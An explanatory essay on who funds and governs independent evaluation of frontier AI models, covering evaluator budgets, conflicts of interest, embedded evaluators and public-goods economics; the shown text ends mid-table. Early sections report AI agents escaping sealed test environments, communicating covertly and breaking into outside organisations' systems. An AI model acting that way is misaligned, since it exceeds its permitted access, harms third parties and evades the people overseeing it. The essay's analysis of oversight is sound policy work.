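# Independent AI risk analysis as a public good: who should pay for it, who should govern it, and when it can be trusted

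## What is independent AI risk analysis, and who pays for it now?

Independent AI risk analysis is the technical study of how AI systems could go wrong or be misused, done by researchers whom the systems' developers do not control. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers work for nonprofit research groups, commercial firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. They study whether a model could help someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon, and whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own) do things nobody told them to do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

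Frontier developers know far more about AI risks than outsiders do, and they write most of what the public can read about them. They publish it mainly in system cards, where they report their tests of a model, usually at its release. Readers have few ways to check these reports. Outside analysts exist to check them, but until recently most relied on donations, and the companies decided what to show them. In the autumn of 2026, developers began asking for more of this scrutiny and offering large sums to fund it. That turned a specialists' question into a practical one: whether society should provide such analysis to everyone, as it does weather forecasts and air-crash investigations, and, if so, who should pay for it and govern it.

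### What the analysts do

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. In an embedded assessment, an outsider, called an embedded evaluator, works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help, and that its staff keep unreleased models in sealed test environments. An evaluator would have the model attack a set of mock networks and count how many it got into. An auditor would request records to check whether the seals, alarms and staff reviews promised in the developer's written safety policy existed on the dates in question. An embedded evaluator would already be working in the developer's office. If a model got out of its test environment during training, they could read the logs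 that afternoon and ask the engineers what they had known.

In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models, for several days. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments its staff believed were sealed, and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Testing a model just before its release comes too late for incidents like these. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," said Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluator Apollo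 Research, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Outsiders now mostly test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which compares current practice with a proposed system of full audits, finds that outside work mainly measures models' capabilities and that few developers take part, all of them voluntarily. A full audit would cover the whole organisation, including its security and governance. Inspectors of nuclear power plants routinely work on site. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside AI evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems, so they can hardly judge whether its internal safeguards are good enough.

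The law has barely begun to fill the gap. Illinois' SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions, but a company could pass that audit without any outsider having tested a model. NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation of developers' models or sets how thorough it must be.

### Money, control and the freedom to publish

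People who call an evaluator "independent" may have any of several things in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a reason to please that company. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extends this concern to evaluators that sell the company other services. "Developer-pays" here means that a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. How much payment biases findings is an empirical question, and there is a good deal of evidence on it from older industries.

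Controlling an analysis means deciding which questions to study, which version of the model to test, and how long the work lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for knowledge of dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four days. OpenAI controlled the schedule, regardless of who paid for the assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. NPR took these figures from SecureBio's own disclosure.

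An evaluator can have strong control over a test without being free to publish the results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides first approved the code that would run the test. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights (the numbers that make up the model) then went into a protected computing enclave, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. This is about as much protection as current technology allows against a developer that might train its model to the test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

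An evaluator can therefore have one of these freedoms without the others, so anyone who wants to rely on a report needs to know whether its evaluator had each one.

### Who tests the models that reach the public

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the best attempt so far to count this work. The researchers listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, then traced each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they could map, developers had run 68% in-house.

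Outsiders did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next, and in some cases a developer helps fund the evaluator that examines it. The evaluators also repeatedly draw their funding from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would occur by chance in any small field, but the researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

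Developers ought to test their own models, so the 68% is less worrying than the recurrence of a single funder. If that funder changed its priorities, the outside check on several developers could weaken at the same time.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, a limitation stated in its abstract. A confidential exercise such as AVERI's test of Gemini is counted only if the developer decides to cite it, and an investigation of an accident inside a company need not appear in any system card. The count also gives a quick run of multiple-choice questions the same weight as a month of expert probing. The 32% that outsiders contributed is therefore a share of citations, and their share of the effort or money could be quite different.

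### The evaluators and their budgets

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known of the private evaluators. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it later became a separate nonprofit, a change announced in September 2023. It measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can complete alone, and it increasingly investigates whether agents might act against their developers' wishes and whether anyone would notice. In 2026 it published a joint risk assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also investigated the attack on Hugging Face with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Two METR employees and a contractor worked on that investigation at OpenAI's request, and METR says it took no payment.

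METR's first large sum came from the Audacious Project, a consortium of philanthropists housed at TED. In October 2024 RAND, the American policy research organisation, announced that the project had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR together for work on tests that all frontier developers could use (RAND, 2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in new commitments from the preceding six months (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

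The two figures do not measure the same thing, since committed money may take years to arrive. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* turns the $71 million into an "annualized" $142 million, which assumes that one burst of fundraising will continue at the same rate. Still, METR's funding has grown, and it now has trouble spending the money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has complained, according to Business Standard, that it cannot hire enough researchers. Barnes has said they are so expensive because METR has to judge technical arguments that depend on the details of how a developer trained its model, and the people who can do that could also work for the developers.

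Other nonprofits are smaller or younger. AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI's policy research team, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and wanted $13 million to support a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in insuring AI, and employees of leading AI developers. Brundage presents the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability, while METR refuses such gifts. Both positions are defensible, and the field has little agreement on which donations are acceptable.

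Apollo Research and Transluce are the organisations most often mentioned alongside METR when developers look for outside help. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the AEF-1 standard. Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation, shows how fragile these organisations' budgets can be. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter essay, cites tax filings in which Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and relied on its reserves, which had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The filing gives no reason for the drop in revenue. It may only reflect the end of a grant cycle, but few organisations could plan a five-year study on such an income.

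Commercial firms have recently found it easier to raise money. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Irregular, a private company, and Faculty, the specialist AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, also evaluate AI models. The government institutes instead get their budgets from legislatures.

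Funding for independent risk analysis mostly pays for salaries and computing time, but some tests require more unusual purchases. One evaluator told Axios that a responsible test of whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying such flaws. Each can cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and the rival bidders include the governments of Russia and North Korea. Buying a hundred would have taken roughly a third to three quarters of all the money METR received in 2024. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and suggested that the evaluator let the model search the internet for new flaws by itself.

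### One large donor

Many of these organisations receive grants recommended by a single philanthropic adviser, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. This estimate may be wrong, because the same essay elsewhere gives $336 million as the organisation's total for all causes since 2011, and the two claims cannot both be true.

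First-hand records still support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI capabilities, publishes the larger donations it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three from Coefficient Giving in 2026: $2.7 million in March, $600,000 in July and $22.7 million in October. That is $26 million in one year from one source. Redwood Research has received about $25 million from the same source in total. Coefficient Giving has itself published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

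Concentration of this kind does harm even if the donor is wise and honest, because an evaluator whose project does not fit the donor's view of what matters has few other funders to ask. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety venture, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million, got nothing, and later wrote that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant is not a neutral source, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also cites a review that found only a few dozen people in the world decide on AI safety grants, many of them junior. With so few people deciding, the whole field can easily miss what one office overlooks.

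The donor, Moskovitz, also has ties to Anthropic, one of the companies under examination. He was an early investor in it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that these ties have influenced a grant, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent this.

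### The charge against METR

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a writer on the newsletter platform Substack, published a post about these connections. He claimed that METR was a watchdog for Anthropic funded with Anthropic's own money, and called for a congressional investigation. Nearly five million people viewed the post. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

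Bass claims that Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares enrich Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR then writes favorably about Anthropic, which raises the value of the shares. Protos reported the claim but did not verify it. Moskovitz and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued them at $500 million that November and later estimated that they made up no more than 0.8% of the company, a stake that could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares sit entirely in the foundation and bring no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving.

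The evidence is weakest for the link to METR. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR has since looked for other donors, and its published list now includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. There is better evidence of a link through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for recommending grants. One of the fund's backers, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. Sacks was therefore right that money connects METR with people who hold a stake in Anthropic, but the connection is indirect, and nobody has shown that it changed a METR finding.

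METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Its rules also bar donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does accept free access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' computing power, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An outside group with METR's budget would struggle to buy that much computing time, and no group can buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR says that free use and work with nonpublic models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some developers' staff, and that people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

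Personal ties of this sort will be hard to avoid while a few companies train nearly everyone who understands the technology. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard and a veteran of nuclear safety work, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Disclosure and recusal can manage conflicts of interest between friends, but the dependence on access is more serious and would remain even if all of METR's donors were beyond reproach.

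### September 2026

The question of who pays might have stayed within the field without the events of one month in 2026. By early September, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were public, and an Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could cause human extinction. On September 10, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano had backed the warning. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, and pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's, to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

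Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would give outsiders similar access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight in the hands of a few entities. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with the premise. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports him saying that a company that lacks confidence in a product should not release it.

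On September 29 President Trump hosted AI industry leaders at the White House and presented the Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, promising to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. The one-page document does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

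A dispute over those gaps followed within about two weeks, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, and said in a public post quoted by CNBC that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

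### Anthropic, Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic had moved first, naming Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, six days after the essay. Accenture's Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, try to provoke the models into misbehaviour (red-teaming), and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area.

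The figure is far larger than any other in the field. Spread evenly, the two companies' money would come to at least $400 million a year, compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR counted as a breakthrough. But the companies only "expect to invest" this money, and spending on building capacity could go to training Accenture's own consultants as easily as to examining Claude. The announcement does not state the fee for the evaluations.

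Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, but it writes, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources," as it had also proposed in a policy framework in June. It says it is paying now because the work is urgent and no settled system of funding exists. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

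Anthropic and Accenture also do a good deal of other business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a joint group to bring Claude to corporate customers, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty published a damaging report, it would therefore be criticizing a product that its parent company, Accenture, sells advice about. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation deal mentioned this conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment.

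On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation. It should also have no other significant commercial business with those developers, and accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reproduces these conditions.

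Accenture meets the condition on ownership, since it is a listed company many times older than Anthropic. It fails the condition on other business under any ordinary reading of "significant". It is less clear whether its pay depends on its findings. Neither company has announced anything that ties the fee to a favourable result, but Anthropic decides whether to renew the contract, and an evaluator can work out which findings might please the client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

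The letter's minimum conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. A firm with no consulting business to protect could therefore take Anthropic's money and meet all the conditions. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it would have to explain why continued access to unreleased models is not a reward that a harsh report might put at risk. Anthropic's stated position on who should pay is stricter than the letter's minimum, because it holds that the developer should eventually stop paying the evaluator directly.

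Anthropic is currently trying two funding arrangements. It will pay Accenture for its work, while METR and other nonprofits are discussing pilots of parts of the same work, funded by their own donors. Nobody has yet created the pooled fund or approved the public budget that is supposed to replace both arrangements.

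## Is risk analysis a public good, and should the public therefore pay?

People who want public funding for AI risk analysis often call it a public good. In everyday speech the term can mean anything that benefits the public, but economists define it more narrowly. By their definition, some of what evaluators produce is a public good and some plainly isn't. Even when an analysis is a public good, that doesn't determine who should pay for it.

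### Two tests and a rule

Most economists today define a public good by two tests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to the 1950s. Paul Samuelson's test, from 1954, is that the good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Two people can enjoy the same symphony but can't eat the same grain of rice. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added that a public good is non-excludable, meaning that the supplier can't keep out people who haven't paid. Someone who pays for a streetlight, for example, can't stop the neighbours from walking home by it. Neither test depends on who supplies the good, so electricity sold by a government is still a private good.

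Some goods pass only one of the tests. A film in a cinema is a "club good", because many people can watch it at once but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. A fish stock is a "common-pool resource", because it is hard to keep people from fishing and each catch leaves fewer fish for others.

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should supply. Each buyer of bread keeps buying until another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. A public good serves everyone at once, so its worth to society is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Society should therefore supply more of it until

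MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB (marginal benefit) is what one more unit is worth to one person, and MC (marginal cost) is what that unit costs to produce.

A market may fail to fund a study that is worth more than it costs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a study of how AI agents break out of sealed test environments costs $20 million. Ten parties (say three insurers, two banks, two cloud-computing companies and three governments) each value the published result at $5 million. The study is worth $50 million to them in total, $30 million more than it costs. But any party that paid for it alone would lose $15 million, so none of them does.

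They could split the bill at $2 million each, and every party would come out $3 million ahead. But an insurer that expects the other nine to go ahead without it does better by refusing, because it gets the $5 million benefit without paying. The others can reason the same way, so the study may never happen. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The ten could agree to go ahead only if everyone pays. That would remove the incentive to free-ride, but any one party could then block the study by refusing to pay. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, people gave more when contributions had to reach a higher threshold, but they were less likely to reach it.

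Samuelson's rule also determines when the parties should stop buying studies. If a further study at the same price would be worth $3 million to each of them, its total value is $30 million and they should buy it. They should stop there if the next one would be worth only $1 million to each.

In practice nobody knows these figures. *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of Samuelson's work on the subject, explains that people can hide what a public good is worth to them in the hope that others will pay. Samuelson proved that a best level of supply exists, but he offered no workable way to find it. A government that surveyed the ten parties would have the same trouble. An insurer would understate the study's value if it expected a bill in proportion to its answer, and could safely exaggerate if it expected taxpayers to cover the cost. Economists have designed payment schemes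 that reward honest answers, but these schemes require large payments.

People also free-ride less than the simple theory predicts. In laboratory games where each player earns most by giving nothing, players typically contribute 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group. Contributions fall as the game goes on, but never to zero. Similarly, donors have given METR and other evaluators tens of millions of dollars for findings that anyone may read. There is therefore reason to expect some risk analysis, but too little.

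### What evaluators produce

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the two tests to AI safety as a whole. It concludes that safety knowledge often behaves like a public good, while the computing power, funding and specialists needed to produce it are rival and excludable. Similarly, some of what evaluators produce behaves like a public good and some does not.

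| Product | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the producer keep out non-payers? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Shared test methods and software | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Published test questions | Yes, if developers train on them | No | Common-pool resource |
| Secret test questions | Yes, each use risks a leak | Yes | Private good |
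| Confidential report to a regulator | No | Yes | Club good |
| Certificate for one model | Yes, it covers only that model | Yes | Private good |
| Debugging for one developer | Yes, it takes up analysts' time | Yes | Private good |

Findings become a public good only when someone publishes them. An evaluator could sell its reports to banks and insurers by subscription, as many research firms do, and earn a steady income. But an extra reader costs almost nothing, so excluding a town council that cannot afford the subscription harms the council and saves almost no money. Publishing the reports for free avoids this harm, but the evaluator then can't earn an income by selling them.

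Only a few officials may read a confidential report to a regulator, but if they use it to stop a dangerous release, everyone is safer, and that safety is a public good. Governments pay for military intelligence on much the same grounds. A report's secrecy therefore does not rule out public payment, although taxpayers cannot see for themselves what they paid for.

Developers get most of the benefit from certificates and debugging, because they can show a certificate to cautious customers or sell a product with fewer faults. Other people may benefit too, but that alone does not make these services public goods. A beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard still earns a living from honey. Developers likewise have good commercial reasons to buy these services, and public funding would mostly replace money they would have spent themselves.

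Test questions are harder to place. A weather station can publish its readings and methods without changing the weather. If an evaluator publishes its questions, however, developers may train their models on them, on purpose or by collecting them along with the rest of the web, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a question's power to tell models apart as

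d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two match, because a question that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between models. The term z measures, from 0 to 1, how far developers or their models can already predict the question. At z = 1, a question is useless even if its difficulty is ideal. Letting only the evaluator read the questions makes them harder to predict, but it also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

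Esposito and Zhang propose to keep the live questions secret and publish nearly everything about the institution that sets them: who governs it, how it chooses its question writers, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. The scores would then be a public good that depends on privately held questions. But secrecy may make some benchmarks less informative. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers, and measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden scoring rewarded. The simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets, but it is a reason to check secret tests against users' experience.

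### Three claims that need separate arguments

Someone can accept any one of these three claims and reject the others: that risk analysis is a public good, that taxpayers should pay for it, and that the state should produce it. Advocates often conflate them. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, the economist James Buchanan treated the choice between government and market supply as a separate question, and he expected the theory of public goods to be only "of some assistance" in answering it.

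*The Organization of Local Public Economies*, a 1987 report by the US federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, distinguishes the "provision" of a public service from its "production". Provision means deciding what the public will get, raising and spending the money, setting standards and checking that the supplier meets them. Production means doing the work. A town that decides to have trash collected twice a week is providing the service, whether its own crews or a contractor's do the work.

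A government could likewise decide that the public needs a yearly test of every frontier model's hacking skills, pay for it, and hire a university or nonprofit to run it. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) favours an arrangement of this kind, with a network of independent institutes at universities or nonprofits that have their own computing resources and money from both government and philanthropy. Conversely, a government institute could employ the analysts and bill the developers, so taxpayers would not pay for the work.

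Societies have also paid for public goods without general taxation. Ships could use Britain's lighthouses without paying, so the lighthouses were often funded by "light dues" charged in port, which were hard to avoid for any ship that needed to load or unload. A regulator could similarly fund published risk analysis through a fee on something developers need, such as permission to sell a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other possible funding sources, including insurers, business customers in high-risk sectors and an industry levy, but finds little evidence on how well any of them would work.

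*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that society needs risk assessments from people without commercial or contractual ties to developers. This is a strong argument against letting a developer hire its own examiner, but it does not show that taxpayers should fund the assessments, since funding from a foundation with no stake in the industry would also keep assessors independent of developers.

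### What "public utility" adds

Some advocates go further and want risk analysis to be a public utility, a status that doesn't depend on whether it is a public good. Electricity and piped water are rival and excludable, so they fail both of economists' tests for a public good, but most societies treat them as utilities because everyone depends on them. A utility's supplier has a duty to serve everyone on fair terms, keep the service running, and follow public rules on price and quality.

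A duty to serve everyone would change whom evaluators work for. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) study proposals for government-licensed private verifiers and object that most current plans focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Many organisations that use AI but don't develop it also need tests, and they rarely have the technical information they need from developers to run them. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and a test of the model alone will not show whether the screening is fair.

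Steady funding would matter at least as much, because a service that the public relied on could not run on an income as erratic as Redwood Research's. Public rules could also set a minimum time for each test, to stop developers from cutting tests short, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's.

A risk analysis utility would be hard to run because analysts are scarce. An electricity company can usually meet new demand by building another power station, but nobody can quickly train more people who understand frontier models. If every hospital and school district could demand an evaluation, the few specialists might be busy with routine requests when a developer was about to deploy something dangerous. The utility would need a rule for deciding who goes first, and an explicit duty to serve everyone would make that rule politically hard to write.

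### The case for public provision

*The Benchmark Ceiling* contains the most developed economic argument for public money, although it covers capability tests in general, not only risk tests. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test's validity B (how precisely its scores reflect an AI model's true quality) depends on investment I. Society does best by maximising V(B) − C(I), the value of valid measurement minus its cost. A private test maker captures only a fraction α of that value, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I) and invests too little. In the ten-party example above, a lone buyer's α would be one tenth.

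They argue that the problem grows as AI improves. Models master the easy questions first, so only questions near the limit of their ability remain informative. Models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction. Each new test has to be harder than the last, and few people can write such questions. As evidence that these people are scarce, they cite data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. These professionals earned on average about 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more.

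Esposito and Zhang therefore want governments to fund tests as they fund other measurement science. They propose public institutes modelled on America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, legally protected from the companies whose models they measure. They add that companies that buy AI now build their own checks, duplicating each other's work and sharing little of it. A public stock of good tests could replace some of that spending.

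The argument that there is a shortfall is convincing, but the size of the shortfall is unknown because nobody has measured α. The model only assumes that α is below one, which is reasonable and enough to produce a shortfall. As the paper concedes, the wage data show what employers pay for difficult work, not what the resulting tests are worth to society. The data also come from a company that supplies the experts who do this work. If AI systems learn to write hard questions with checkable answers, the cost of new tests may stop rising. The comparison with NIST understates the running costs, because a reference weight can last for decades while an AI test may need replacing after a year or two. A one-time grant to build a laboratory would therefore achieve little.

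Another argument for public provision does not depend on market failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that citizens should provide certain goods, such as roads, parks and schools, together and on equal terms even if a market could supply them. Findings about AI risk arguably belong among these goods, because people who disagree about an AI law can argue properly only if they can all read the evidence, including those who would never have bought a subscription.

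### Why developers might owe the money

The main alternative to taxation is the principle that polluters should pay. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage its smoke causes will produce too much, because its prices leave out that cost. Developers create the need for risk analysis in a similar way. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies which create the risk and profit from it should pay for verification, but should not choose who carries it out. They want to keep verifiers independent of developers without burdening taxpayers.

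The principle concerns incentives as well as fairness, because free examinations would give the largest subsidies to the models that are hardest to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would bring its developer $15 million in profit but needs a $20 million examination before anyone can release it safely. If taxpayers pay for the examination, the developer goes ahead and society may lose $5 million on the project, leaving aside any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. If the developer has to pay, it drops the model or finds a design that is cheaper to examine.

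Blomquist and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the public-good framing, warn that collective responsibility for AI safety must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers. One way to keep developers accountable is to divide the work between them and outside evaluators. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to produce the basic models of how their systems could cause harm, and evaluators to test, challenge and extend those models with independent information.

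The polluter-pays principle works best where the analysis concerns one company's product. It is much harder to apply to a test method that every developer uses, or to a study of how agents from different companies behave together, because no single company is responsible for paying. A levy could spread the cost across the industry, while taxation makes more sense for research used well beyond the industry, or for risks whose source nobody can yet identify. There is thus a good case for charging developers for examining their own models and using public money for the knowledge and tools behind those examinations. The two tests for a public good don't determine how much of that shared cost the industry should bear, which is a political choice.

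### Displaced donors and government failure

Public money may also displace private money. In studies of American public radio, each dollar of government spending reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. If the same held for AI risk analysis, a $100 million public programme would increase total funding by $81 million to $88 million.

Radio stations have many small donors, however, while AI risk analysis has a few large ones who can all change what they fund at once. A new public budget might persuade Coefficient Giving, for example, to spend its money elsewhere, which would do little harm if the money went to neglected questions. It would be worse if the developers cut their funding, because taxpayers would then be paying for work that the companies had been willing to fund. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding, but whether this would relieve it of the cost depends on whether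 developers have to pay into the pool.

Even when a market supplies too little of a good, a government may not do better. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so a dollar of revenue costs society more than a dollar. At a hypothetical cost of $1.30 per dollar raised, the $20 million study would cost society $26 million. That would be worth paying if the study were worth $50 million, but not if it were worth $25 million.

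A public institute would also have no prices to guide its spending. When customers want more of something, its price rises and suppliers produce more. An official with $10 million to spend on either biological or cybersecurity tests has no such signal, and may fund whatever caused alarm most recently. Expert panels and consultation can help, but the people consulted may have reasons to exaggerate.

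Public funding also does not remove the incentive to influence the results. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company gains more from influencing the choice of questions as scores come to matter more for regulation and reputation, and scores on an official government test would matter a great deal. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed. Hatheway raised this kind of concern in May 2026, when the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to develop options for vetting new models. Taxpayers would have funded oversight that the companies under review had helped to design.

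## Does the source of the money change what analysts find?

Developers, donors and governments all prefer some findings to others, and an evaluator who disappoints one of them may lose income. Whether that changes what the evaluator reports depends on how much the evaluator would lose by reporting falsely. A simple inequality compares the two losses.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a paying client's model and must either report it or write a clean report. Counting only money, the evaluator gains from honesty if

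p × L > F

Here p is the chance that somebody catches a false report. L is what the evaluator would lose if caught, such as other clients, a licence or a lawsuit. F is the future income the evaluator would lose by giving an honest but unfavourable report, because the client would hire someone else next time.

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. An honest but unfavorable report would end the contract, so F is $5 million. The chance that someone would catch a false report (p) is 10%, and the evaluator would then lose $20 million in other business (L), so p × L is $2 million. On average, the evaluator is $3 million better off lying. Changing one term alone would reverse this only if p rose above 25%, L rose above $50 million, or F fell below $2 million.

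Most proposed reforms act on one of the three terms.

| Reform | Term | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the evaluator | F falls | The client can't replace a critic |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee | F falls | Pay doesn't depend on pleasing the client |
| Evaluators rotate between clients | F falls | Fewer years of fees are at stake |
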